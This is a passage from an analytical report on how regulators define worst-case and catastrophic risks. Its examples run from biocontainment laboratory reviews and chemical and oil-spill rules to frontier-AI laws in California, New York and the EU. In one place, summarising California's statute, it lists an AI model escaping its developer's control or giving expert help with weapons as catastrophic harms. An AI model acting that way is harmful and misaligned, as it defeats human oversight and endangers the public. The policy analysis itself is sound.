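The committee also did not consider the centrifuge accident reasonably foreseeable, because it required careless work, several engineering failures and a lack of administrative controls all at once. The committee knew of no documented case of such a combination in an American laboratory. Even so, the Army may have understated the accident's effects. In the committee's view, an exceptionally large release might endanger people, but no reasonably foreseeable event would cause one. It considered ordinary mishaps more credible scenarios,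 such as a needlestick, or a worker who ignores proper practice and breathes in an organism without noticing. The Army had also said little about the possibility that an employee might release an agent on purpose, which was a significant concern for residents.

None of this changed the decision. Congress had fixed the site and construction had begun, so the committee did not ask for a corrected analysis. It had high confidence that the new laboratory would protect workers and the public, but it based this confidence on the institute's procedures, security and falling number of infections, not on the worst-case calculation. The National Research Council advised the Army to write detailed guidance on assessing hazards from infectious agents. It noted that the appendix on the content of impact statements in the Army's existing handbook did not explicitly mention human health.

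### Livermore and the Ninth Circuit

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is a nuclear weapons laboratory under the Energy Department. In 2002 the department approved a small Level 3 building there based on an environmental assessment, a short study agencies use to decide whether they need a full impact statement. Tri-Valley CAREs, a local anti-nuclear group, sued in 2003. In October 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the assessment except for its failure to consider a terrorist attack. The court relied on its ruling earlier that year in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. According to Tri-Valley CAREs, the Livermore case was only the second in which the court had required an agency to consider terrorism in an environmental review, and the first against the Energy Department.

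The Department of Energy responded with interim guidance on "intentional destructive acts" and revised the assessment accordingly. Like the later Boston assessment, the *Final Revised Environmental Assessment* (2008) gives no frequency for attacks, because analysts cannot quantify a determined person's intent. The department therefore adopted a rule from security system design, where planners start by assuming that an attack will occur, whatever its probability. It then compared the possible harm with what terrorists could do if the laboratory did not exist.

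Because the number of possible attacks is unlimited, the department sorted them into three types and treated each differently: a direct attack on the building, theft by an outsider and theft by an insider.

### A plane crash compared with a centrifuge accident

The department argued that a direct attack, such as a suicidal plane crash or a bomb, would release no more than another centrifuge accident with Q fever, which came from an earlier Army study of laboratories across the country. It reasoned that the building would hold only small quantities, a fire would kill many of the organisms, and sunlight and dry air would kill more. It expected the accident to do less harm at Livermore than in the Army study, because the nearest member of the public was half a mile away, the wind was stronger and the filters were better than the Army had assumed. The NIH later used the same bounding argument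 in Boston.

Nuclear Watch, a campaign group, objected to the 2007 draft. It said the department was too optimistic about how much an attack would destroy and had not explained its inputs, such as velocity or weight.

A larger gap in the comparison is that a plane that breaks the building open could let air bypass the filters. In the centrifuge accident the air still passes through them, although the Army assumed that they caught only 95 per cent of the organisms. Without that filtering, 20 times as much would escape from the same airborne amount. Distance, fire and the small stock might make up for this, but the department did not calculate whether they would. Elsewhere in the assessment it had declined to analyse a catastrophic release any further, because the Army considered one too unlikely to be reasonably foreseeable. The only accident it quantified therefore left the building standing.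 The NIH's bound in Boston was stronger because it assumed a total collapse with no containment.

### Theft from outside and from inside

For theft by an outsider, the department considered only the risk that the new building would add. It counted more than 1,350 comparable facilities in the country, most of them academic or clinical and less well guarded, and many of the agents also occur in nature. A thief would have easier options, so one more laboratory made no measurable difference to the risk.

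This is an argument from marginal risk, and it could be used to approve any of the other 1,350 facilities. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a theft in any year. Adding one more facility raises the expected number of thefts from 0.0135 to 0.01351 a year, which looks negligible. Yet there would be a theft at one of the facilities about once every 74 years, a risk that assessors would never find significant if they considered each facility separately.

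The argument also relied on good security. The department cited a review from 2004 that had given Livermore's guards the highest possible rating. Later in 2008, inspectors staged a mock attack on the site's nuclear materials store and gave the guards the lowest possible rating. The department concluded that the new rating did not seriously change its assessment of the biological laboratory.

Theft by an insider was the most serious case. The department accepted that a motivated employee could remove a small vial and that theft from any such laboratory could have very serious consequences. It used the 2001 anthrax letters as a model and assumed that a similar attack might infect tens of people and kill a few. It said that "limitless other scenarios" were possible, some of them catastrophic, but did not analyse them.

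The department then dismissed insider theft because it did not expect it to happen. Fewer than ten people, all screened, would normally have access, and a thief would still have to produce and prepare the agent, which even state programmes had found difficult. These may be good reasons to think theft unlikely, but the department had called the likelihood of an attack unknowable and said it would assume one regardless. It did so for the direct attack, where the consequences seemed small, but used likelihood to dismiss theft, the scenario with the worst consequences.

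An incident in 2005 gave some reason to doubt its confidence in access controls. A former employee packed anthrax samples at Livermore for shipment to two other laboratories. Some vials leaked, and five workers at one of those laboratories were exposed, though none fell ill. Federal officials alleged that the person's authorisation to handle such agents had lapsed, and the University of California paid $450,000 to settle the matter.

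### The second Livermore ruling

Tri-Valley CAREs sued again in 2008 and lost. In *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy*, Smith (2012) held for the Ninth Circuit that the department had taken the required "hard look" at terrorism. He accepted the centrifuge accident as a bound because the model measured the outer limits of a release, whatever triggered it. Like Saris in Boston, he deferred to the agency's experts, so he did not ask whether it was the best model. His opinion does not discuss how the bound would change without the filters.

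The group wanted the department to assess the risk of theft by an outsider for the Livermore area. Smith allowed the national comparison because nothing in the record showed that this laboratory was a more attractive target than the others. On theft by an insider, he said the law requires only a "convincing statement" of why a full impact statement was unnecessary, not empirical analysis. He described the department's reasoning as a "thorough two-step probabilistic analysis", although the department had said it could not accurately quantify the probability of a successful attack.

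The group also tried to submit a National Research Council report on the weaknesses of centrifuge models to the court. The opinion does not name the report, but its subject and date fit the Fort Detrick review. Smith upheld the lower court's refusal to admit it, partly because the group had not followed a local filing rule and partly because the report was completed about two years after the lawsuit began. The ruling therefore shows that a court may accept such a comparison, but it is weak evidence that the comparison was scientifically sound. The laboratory had been open since February 2009, three years before the ruling, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Federal appeals court upholds LLNL center*.

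### Kansas and the probability of a release

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, was to replace an ageing animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, off Long Island. It would study foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals, as well as diseases deadly to people. Before choosing the site, the Department of Homeland Security prepared an impact statement that modelled how foot-and-mouth disease might spread. Such a model assumes that a release has already happened, so it can be used to estimate how large an outbreak might become, but not how likely a release is.

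The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the department's analysis. Congress then withheld construction money until the department had assessed the risks at the Kansas site and the National Research Council had reviewed the result.

This assessment, completed in 2010, implied a nearly 70 per cent chance that, during the laboratory's 50-year life, foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection outside it, according to WATTAgNet's *National Research Council Questions Safety of Proposed Biocontainment Lab in Kansas*. Such an escape would cost the American economy at least $9 billion. If the risk is the same every year, a 70 per cent chance over 50 years is about 2.4 per cent a year, or one such escape in about 42 years. The National Research Council found that the department had used flawed methods and assumptions that may have underestimated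 the risk.

Congress ordered a revision and again withheld the money. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* called the department's 2012 version a "substantial improvement", with more conventional methods and a more quantitative and transparent analysis. But the reviewers still concluded that it did not adequately characterise the risks, according to Infection Control Today's *DHS Issues Report on Risks of Proposed Kansas Biocontainment Lab* (2012).

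Even with better methods, such a figure still depends on its inputs. Suppose staff at an invented laboratory leave the containment area 20,000 times a year, make a decontamination mistake on 1 exit in 1,000, and infect an animal outside through 1 mistake in 1,000. The chance of at least one outside infection is then about 2 per cent a year and 64 per cent over 50 years. If both rates are ten times lower, the chance over 50 years falls to 1 per cent. An analyst could defend either pair of rates before the laboratory is built, because nobody has observed its staff at work. Multiplying the rates would also understate the risk if one failure made the other more likely, as with the earthquake and the theft in Boston.

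The department's 2012 assessment defined risk as expected harm. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) accepted this as current practice but warned that it hides the difference between likely small events and unlikely large ones. For example, a certain loss of $10 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected cost, but a farm insurance fund could cover the $10 million loss and might be ruined by the $10 billion one.

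Both Kansas assessments covered only accidental releases. The National Research Council notes that they excluded terrorist acts and malicious threats. The department had estimated security risks at the candidate sites in a separate study. The 70 per cent figure therefore does not depend on guesses about attackers, but it also omits theft and sabotage, so it is not the total risk of having the laboratory.

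### Which decisions each method can support

An estimate of a release's consequences that doesn't include its likelihood, like the one for Fort Detrick, can help an official prepare for an emergency. If the calculation is right, it shows how far contamination could reach and how many people might need treatment. But the official can't use it to judge whether a stronger filter is worth more than better training, because that depends on how often each would prevent an accident.

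The Livermore comparison suits an official who has already accepted the risk of a severe accident and has evidence that the accident is the upper limit. There was no comparable accident to use for theft.

An official needs a probability, like the one estimated for Kansas, to weigh the expected damage against the cost of a safer design or another site. The official would also need to know how much that probability changes with its least certain inputs, since the range behind a single figure can be as wide as 1 to 64 per cent.

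Timing limited the influence of the Fort Detrick and Livermore analyses. The Army had started building before the Fort Detrick review appeared, and the Livermore laboratory had already been built when the Energy Department finished its analysis of terrorism. In Kansas, however, Congress withheld construction money until the reviewers had reported.

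## What the law defines: worst-case releases and catastrophic harm

American law has no general definition of a worst case, which is partly why the laboratory assessors in Boston, Fort Detrick and Livermore could each stop at a different point. Some laws define the worst case for a particular kind of release, mainly of chemicals or oil, precisely enough for an engineer to calculate it. The recent laws on advanced AI instead describe how much harm is catastrophic and leave most of the scenario to the developer.

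### Chemical accidents

Under part 68 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires sites that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to calculate how far an accident could reach beyond their boundaries. EPA's *Worst-case release from smaller process with larger distance to endpoint* explains that the operator must look for the vessel or pipe failure that would release "the largest quantity of a regulated substance" and whose effects would reach furthest. That reach is measured to an endpoint, a level of exposure fixed in the rule, such as a concentration of gas in the air that could seriously injure people.

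The worst case depends on how far a release would reach as well as on its quantity. Suppose a factory has a 100-tonne tank in the middle of its site and a 60-tonne tank of the same chemical, under higher pressure, beside the fence. If gas from the smaller tank would reach further beyond the fence, a release from that tank is the worst case.

The rule also prescribes the release conditions. For a toxic gas, the operator normally assumes that the whole quantity escapes within ten minutes, in a light wind and stable air that keep the cloud concentrated. Two engineers who follow these instructions should get similar answers, even if they disagree about how dangerous the factory is.

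The rule counts one vessel at a time, which excludes worse events that are easy to imagine, such as both tanks failing together. Even if a pipe with a closed valve connects two tanks, the operator counts only the one that holds more, according to EPA guidance. A site may have to report more than one worst case, for example if a release from another part of the factory would threaten different neighbours, but it doesn't have to add the releases together.

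Operators can also reduce the quantity by limiting how much they store. If written procedures keep the 100-tonne tank half full, it counts as 50 tonnes. EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst case release quantity* explains that the agency allows this because such controls had been reliable in the past and because giving credit for them would encourage more sites to use them. EPA therefore chose its definition partly to influence operators' behaviour, not only to predict accidents.

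The definition leaves out probability. A tank that would fail once in 100 years and one that would fail once in a million years have the same worst case if they hold the same chemical under the same conditions. The rule partly makes up for this by also requiring operators to study an alternative accident that is more likely. Emergency planners therefore get both an outer limit and a scenario closer to what they might face. The requirement was still in the regulations as of February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal rules.

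### Oil spills

The Clean Water Act, the main U.S. federal law on water pollution, defines the worst case for a ship as "a discharge in adverse weather conditions of its entire cargo". For an onshore or offshore facility, it is "the largest foreseeable discharge in adverse weather conditions".

The definition for ships is the easier one to apply because a ship cannot spill more oil than it carries. It is also severe. When the *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska in March 1989, it spilled over ten million gallons, then the largest oil spill in American history. That was about a fifth of its cargo, so the legal worst case for the ship would have been about five times as large.

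The word "foreseeable" makes the definition for facilities less exact, but regulations specify how to calculate the worst case. For certain facilities that transfer oil to and from ships, the operator starts with the entire capacity of the tanks needed to keep the pipelines running. CustomsMobile's *Worst case discharge*, a copy of the rule checked in February 2026, shows that the full capacity counts even if the tank has a barrier around it to catch spills. This is stricter than the EPA's chemical rule, which allows a smaller worst case if the operator keeps the tank half full.

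The operator then adds the oil that would escape from the pipes. FindLaw's *Worst case discharge* reproduces the formula, which can be written as:

*pipe discharge = (time to discover the leak + time to stop the flow) × maximum flow rate + oil left in the pipe*

Suppose staff at a hypothetical oil terminal could take an hour to notice a leak and half an hour to stop it. If oil flows at 2,000 barrels an hour and 500 barrels remain in the pipe, the discharge is 3,500 barrels. The operator must use the longest times, based on records of past discharges or, where there are none, on a best estimate. Someone still has to judge how quickly staff would react, but that judgement affects one number in a fixed formula, and an inspector can question it.

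Even two EPA rules that both base the worst case on the largest quantity can differ on how to count interconnected containers. The chemical accident rule treats them as single vessels. The rule on discharges of hazardous substances into water, reproduced by eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists them as a separate category. A legal worst case depends on how many failures a regulator decided to include, and regulators can reasonably make different choices.

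### Releases that can grow

These definitions work because the harm comes from a finite quantity that can only become weaker as it spreads. But a contagious agent can multiply after it escapes. If each infected person infects two others and nobody is immune, one case leads to 1,024 cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases reaches those numbers only about seven rounds sooner.

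The starting quantity has even less influence on the final total. In the simplest model of an epidemic with an R0 of 2, about 80 per cent of the population is eventually infected, whether the outbreak began with one case or 100, as long as it does not die out by chance at the start. The largest quantity in a single container, which determines the worst case for a tank of chlorine, is therefore a poor guide to the worst case for a contagious virus. The number of people infected depends on immunity, how often people meet, and how quickly health authorities respond.

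In principle, a disease can infect at most the whole population. But that limit is the same for every disease that could spread that widely, so an analyst cannot use it to compare them.

Because toxins do not reproduce and anthrax rarely spreads between people, a regulator could define the worst release of either from a laboratory much as the EPA does for a chemical, by measuring the amount stored. This would not work for an attacker who makes the agent, because there is no registered container to measure. The quantity would depend on the attacker's skill, time and money, and help from an AI model might change these.

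A legislature could still prescribe the missing conditions, for instance by requiring every assessor to assume an R0 of 2 and a response that begins after 30 days. Assessors could then calculate the number of victims. But the result would reflect little except those assumptions, whereas a factory's worst case depends partly on the actual size of its tanks.

### The federal worst-case rule of 1978

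For eight years, the United States had a worst-case requirement that applied to almost any kind of environmental harm. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before deciding on them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued binding regulations on how to do this.

One of these covered missing information. An agency had to obtain any fact it needed for its decision if it could do so at a reasonable cost. If the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how to obtain the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it went ahead, its impact statement had to include a worst-case analysis and some indication of how probable the worst case was. Unlike the chemical and oil rules, this one required agencies to consider likelihood,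 but it set no probability below which they could ignore an event.

The requirement worked fairly well where the harm had a natural limit. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court required the Army Corps of Engineers to consider the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo at a proposed oil port in Texas. The Clean Water Act now defines the worst case for ships in essentially the same way. Other projects had no such limit on the harm they could cause.

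In August 1983, the Council tried to solve this problem by proposing guidance that would apply the requirement only to events above an initial threshold of probability. Some commenters agreed, but others believed this would weaken the study of improbable events with severe consequences, and the Council withdrew the proposal the following year. The assessors in Boston later used such a threshold, but only for a single building.

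### Credible evidence instead of a worst case

The Council then decided to replace the rule. It received 161 responses to a first notice and 184 to a formal proposal in 1985. Of the 184, 81 came from business and industry and 30 from public interest groups. Most commenters on the proposal favoured a change. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, told the Council that the requirement had no discernible link to the disciplines that deal with uncertainty, and that it was therefore unsurprising that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

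The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) called the old requirement unproductive and said it could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Under the new rule, an agency that could not obtain information about a reasonably foreseeable harm had to disclose that the information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the harm by methods that scientists generally accept. It also had to report opposing views that met the same standard.

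The new rule still required agencies to study catastrophic effects with a low probability. These effects counted as "reasonably foreseeable" if the analysis had credible scientific support, was not "pure conjecture" and fell within the rule of reason, a legal principle that limits an analysis to what is sensible. The rule therefore limited the worst case by the quality of the evidence and set no minimum probability. For example, an epidemic expected once in a million years could qualify if specialists could support each step with accepted methods.

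An evidence test can miss real dangers that have little evidence behind them, such as accidents with new or poorly understood agents, which the 2007 Boston draft left out. If an assessor excludes scenarios for lack of data, the least understood dangers disappear from the assessment. The rule reduces this problem by requiring the agency to disclose missing information, so readers can at least see what the agency did not know.

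### The deer of the Methow Valley

Removing the requirement from the regulations did not immediately end it. Fogleman's law review article *Worst Case Analyses* examines whether NEPA itself still required such studies. The Ninth Circuit thought it did, holding that the 1978 rule had merely written down what earlier court decisions already required.

The Supreme Court settled the question in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* on 1 May 1989. The case concerned a proposed ski resort in Washington State. The state's game department thought development could more than halve the local mule deer herd, which it put at more than 30,000 animals. The Forest Service estimated a loss of perhaps 15 per cent and acknowledged that effects away from the ski slopes were hard to predict. The Ninth Circuit had ruled that if the Forest Service could not make a reasoned estimate, it had to analyse the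 worst case.

The Supreme Court reversed the ruling. It found that the earlier decisions had required agencies to describe harms despite uncertainty, but had not required a worst-case analysis. It also found that the Council had good reasons to change its rule, and quoted the Council's complaint that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding another variable to the scenario. The National Research Council encountered the same difficulty in Boston 18 years later.

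The Court did not explain how far an analysis of the deer should go. The worst case, losing the whole herd, would have been easy to identify but of little use to an official trying to choose between 15 and 50 per cent. The upper limit of an epidemic is unhelpful in the same way.

A worse estimate would not have stopped the resort either. The Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", and that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the project even if it expected to lose the whole herd. Massachusetts courts later required a worst-case scenario involving a contagious pathogen for the Boston laboratory, but under state law.

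*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, another law review article, points out that the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground while the Court was preparing its opinion, and that the spill overwhelmed the efforts to contain it. The following year, Congress added the worst-case discharge to the Clean Water Act. The Court's decision and Congress's are compatible, because a general duty to find the worst case may be unworkable even though a specific duty to plan for the loss of a tanker's full cargo, which doesn't require endless hypothesizing, is workable.

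### What remains since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had instructed the Council on Environmental Quality to issue binding regulations. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) then withdrew all of those regulations, including the 1986 rule on missing information, effective 11 April. The Council had concluded that it might have no authority to bind other agencies without the 1977 order, and did not claim that the 1986 rule had failed.

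The removal became final in January 2026. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) reports that the Council on Environmental Quality received about 108,000 submissions, most of them form letters, and that none changed the Council's conclusion about its authority.

NEPA still requires impact statements, and since Congress amended it in 2023, the statute itself refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Katherine Scarlett, the Council's chairman, outlined the remaining duties in a memorandum to agencies, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025). She notes that an agency must do new research only if it is essential to a choice between alternatives and the cost and time are reasonable. The memorandum includes a non-binding template for agencies' own procedures.

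Many agencies have rewritten those procedures. Harvard's environmental and energy law programme lists the departments of Energy and Defense among those that published changes in July 2025 (Harvard EELP, *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately*, 2026). The Energy Department, which assessed the Livermore laboratory, still focuses its review on "reasonably foreseeable" effects, according to the introduction to its July 2026 procedures (Department of Energy, 2026).

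The phrase therefore remains in the law without the government-wide rule that explained how to apply it to improbable catastrophes. An agency might still decide that a laboratory-caused epidemic is reasonably foreseeable, but no Council regulation now requires it to include one when credible evidence supports the possibility. Courts are also less likely to intervene, because the Supreme Court told them in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) to defer substantially to agencies on what to analyse and in how much detail. The Court also held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, such as those a third party would have to start. Because that holding is about projects, it does not settle whether an agency must consider a crime such as the theft of a pathogen.

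### California's threshold for catastrophic risk

The harm an AI model could help cause has no fixed limit like the capacity of a tank or the size of a cargo. The laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, start from the size of the harm and do not try to define a worst case.

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the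 control of its developer or user.

A threshold number of victims makes the definition more precise than the word "catastrophic" alone. An attack that kills 20 people and seriously injures 40 counts, because deaths and injuries are added together. Two unrelated attacks with 30 victims each would not count unless the property damage was large enough. The Energy Department's insider-theft scenario for Livermore, in which tens of people are infected and a few die, might or might not meet the threshold.

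The threshold sets a minimum level of harm, unlike the chemical and oil rules, which define a worst case. An attack with 51 victims and one that kills a billion people both exceed it, and the law doesn't specify which of them a developer should test for.

"Foreseeable and material" must exclude some scenarios, but the law doesn't attach a probability to either word. Suppose one developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack, and another estimates a 1 in 10 million chance for a similar model. The first might call the risk material and the second might not, and both could be reading the statute correctly. The Massachusetts court faced a similar problem with the word "likely" and applied it to the damage after a release. That solution is harder to adopt under California's wording, because "foreseeable" describes the risk as a whole.

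"Expert-level assistance" describes the model's contribution but not the attacker, who could be a beginner who has never worked in a laboratory or a scientist who needs advice from a different specialty. A test with beginners would be informative about the first case but almost useless for the second. The definition also does not specify whether the developer may assume that suppliers would refuse an order or that the police would notice the plot.

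The law is more specific about the baseline. It excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general model that others can build on). An answer copied from a textbook is therefore excluded, but a developer can't excuse an answer by showing that a rival's chatbot also gives it. This solves part of the problem of moving baselines, because the baseline doesn't rise each time someone releases a more capable chatbot. However, the exclusion applies only to information. If a model works out why an experiment failed, it is less clear what would count as a "substantially similar" public source.

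### What California requires developers to disclose

The law places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply safeguards. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

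A developer could meet these requirements without describing an attacker, a route to harm or the defences it assumed. A threshold is hard to explain without any of these details, but the law leaves the amount of detail to the developer. The law also lets developers remove material from the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and a detailed biological scenario would be an obvious thing to remove.

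Once a developer publishes its framework, it must comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promises to test whether its model can help a trained biologist, but tests only beginners, may be in breach, while a company that promised only to test beginners would not be. The law therefore enforces whichever scenario the developer chose, so a cautious legal department may prefer a vague one.

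### New York and the difference between severity and strictness

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed considerably between its passage and its final form. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Creating or using a biological weapon was one way such harm could occur. That version also prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

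Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, which enacted them in 2026. The amended act largely follows California's. It uses California's threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion and its wording on expert-level assistance with weapons, and it requires large developers to publish a similar framework. The amendments removed the prohibition on release. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

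The amendments lowered the number of victims that makes a harm catastrophic, but they also removed the express ban on releasing a model when the developer finds such a risk. The law therefore became weaker in that respect, even though the lower threshold makes it look stricter. A severity threshold has to be judged together with what happens when a developer crosses it. The choice of scenario could have decided whether a model was legal to release under the original act, but under the final act it mostly determines what the developer has to write down and then follow.

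An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the phrase "mass casualties" for weapons without giving a number. The figure of 50 avoids arguments over what "mass" means, but there is no scientific reason for a developer to be less concerned about an attack with 49 victims.

### Systemic risk and scenarios in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale, but the definition sets no minimum number of victims. The Act presumes that a model has capabilities this advanced if its training used more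 than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's figure.

The definition does not mention biological weapons, but a recital (an introductory passage that helps readers interpret the law) refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and to how models could lower barriers to developing or using weapons. The binding articles require providers of these models to test them, including adversarially, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

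The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, and one of them is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This risk covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors and models that significantly increase the damage those actors could do. A model that teaches laboratory basics might enable many more people to carry out an attack, while another might be useless to beginners but help a few specialists cause far more harm. A developer that tests for only one of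 these scenarios would miss part of the risk.

The Code also explicitly requires scenarios, which the American laws do not. Signatories must develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, model how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number, a range of scores or a verbal description. When signatories test a model, their elicitation must match what the attackers in the relevant scenario could realistically do.

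The developer still chooses which attackers to consider, and the Code sets no minimum probability or number of deaths. It also requires signatories to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, but lets them choose the level. The Commission's AI Office can challenge these choices because it receives a report on each model that includes the reasoning behind the assessment. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

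The public may see much less. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive details. Outsiders may therefore be unable to find out whether a company considered a trained attacker, much as Boston residents could not read the security study.

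## National assessments of biological attack in the United States and Britain

Like companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, governments decide for themselves which attackers to consider when they plan for biological attacks on their own territory. American analysts tried to give a probability to every attack they considered. British officials instead write a severe but plausible scenario for each risk, then judge how likely and how harmful it would be.

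### Multiplying along an event tree

A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the threat from biological weapons regularly, so that the government could adjust its spending on biodefence. According to the National Research Council, the department completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment on 31 January 2006 and issued the report that October. The assessment covered 28 agents, six of them contagious.

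The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that starts with an attempted attack and branches at each later choice or event. One set of branches might represent the attacker's choice of agent, another the choice of target, and another whether the authorities stop the attack in time. Experts, including intelligence analysts, estimated how likely each branch was. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that attack, and multiplying that chance by the harm the attack would do gives its risk.

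Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a group attempts an attack in 10 per cent of years, picks a certain agent and target 30 per cent of the time, and escapes detection half the time. The chance of that attack is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5 per cent a year. If it would kill 200 people on average, it adds three expected deaths a year. An analyst who does this for every sequence of events can add up the results for each agent and compare the totals.

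The experts gave a range of values for each probability. A computer drew many sets of values from these ranges and worked through the tree with each set, so the output showed how uncertain the estimates were. The department thought this essential because a ranking based on single figures would have looked more reliable than it was.

### Attackers who respond to defences

DHS asked the National Research Council to review the method. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised mathematical and statistical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data could support, and how the department represented terrorists' behaviour. The department had treated an attacker's decisions as events with fixed probabilities, even though attackers respond to defences. In a reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) quoted the committee's central objection,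 that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

An invented example shows the difference this makes. An attacker can choose between two targets, A and B, and an attack on either has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. A successful attack would kill 1,000 people at A or 600 at B. Experts think the attacker will choose A 70 per cent of the time. The expected death toll from an attempt is 440, made up of 350 at A (0.7 × 0.5 × 1,000) and 90 at B (0.3 × 0.5 × 600). The government can buy a defence for either target that cuts the chance of success there to 10 per cent.

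If the probabilities of attack are fixed, defending A reduces the expected toll from 440 to 160. But an attacker who can see the defence and wants to kill as many people as possible will switch to B, because an attack on A now causes 100 expected deaths while an attack on B still causes 300.

| Targets defended | Expected deaths per attempt, fixed probabilities | Expected deaths per attempt, attacker adapts |
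|---|---|---|
| Neither | 440 | 500 |
| A only | 160 | 300 |
| B only | 368 | 500 |
| Both | 88 | 100 |

The fixed probabilities overstate the benefit of defending A and understate the danger that remains afterwards. With them, defending B appears to save 72 lives per attempt whether or not A is defended. If the attacker adapts, defending B saves nobody while A is undefended, because the attacker would choose A anyway, but it saves 200 lives once A is defended. An official using the fixed probabilities might defend A, see that defending B as well would save only 72 lives, and stop there.

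The committee wanted the department to model attackers as intelligent adversaries who watch American preparations and choose whatever best serves their aims. The model would then calculate the probability of an attack on B, which would change whenever the government changed its defences.

### The department's reply

DHS answered that its experts had already taken attackers' reasoning into account, because intelligence analysts considered what a group wanted and knew when they estimated how likely it was to choose a certain target. The department said that a member of the committee, Stephen Pollock, had defended this idea at a meeting in February 2007.

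This is a reasonable answer for the defences that existed when the analysts gave their estimates. But the 70 per cent figure in the example describes an attacker who faces an undefended A. Once the government defends A, the experts have to estimate a new figure, because the tree cannot produce one. The directive had asked for assessments that would help the government adjust its spending, so the effect of a new defence was one of the main things officials needed to know.

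The department had a stronger argument against the committee's alternative, which it called "worst-case based planning" because the proposed models assumed that attackers always know which choices will do the most harm. DHS pointed out that after a decade of work on computer models, the US government still could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. Terrorists would know less, and some of their aims are hard to express as a number of deaths. A realistic model would need data on what harm attackers *believe* they would cause, and the department had none.

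In the example, an attacker who doesn't notice the new defence will still go to A and cause only 100 expected deaths. Any mixture of the two choices gives a figure between 100 and 300, including the 160 from the fixed probabilities. The model with an adaptive attacker therefore gives the worst expected result for each set of defences, which is useful for finding a weak point but would usually be too pessimistic as a forecast.

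DHS also asked two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to poll specialists and review the literature. The department concluded that using experts' estimates of how likely terrorists were to make particular choices was reasonable at best and a matter of scientific debate at worst. Because the department commissioned this work to answer its critics, the work is stronger evidence that specialists disagreed about the method than that the department was right to use it.

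### Relative risk and the later assessments

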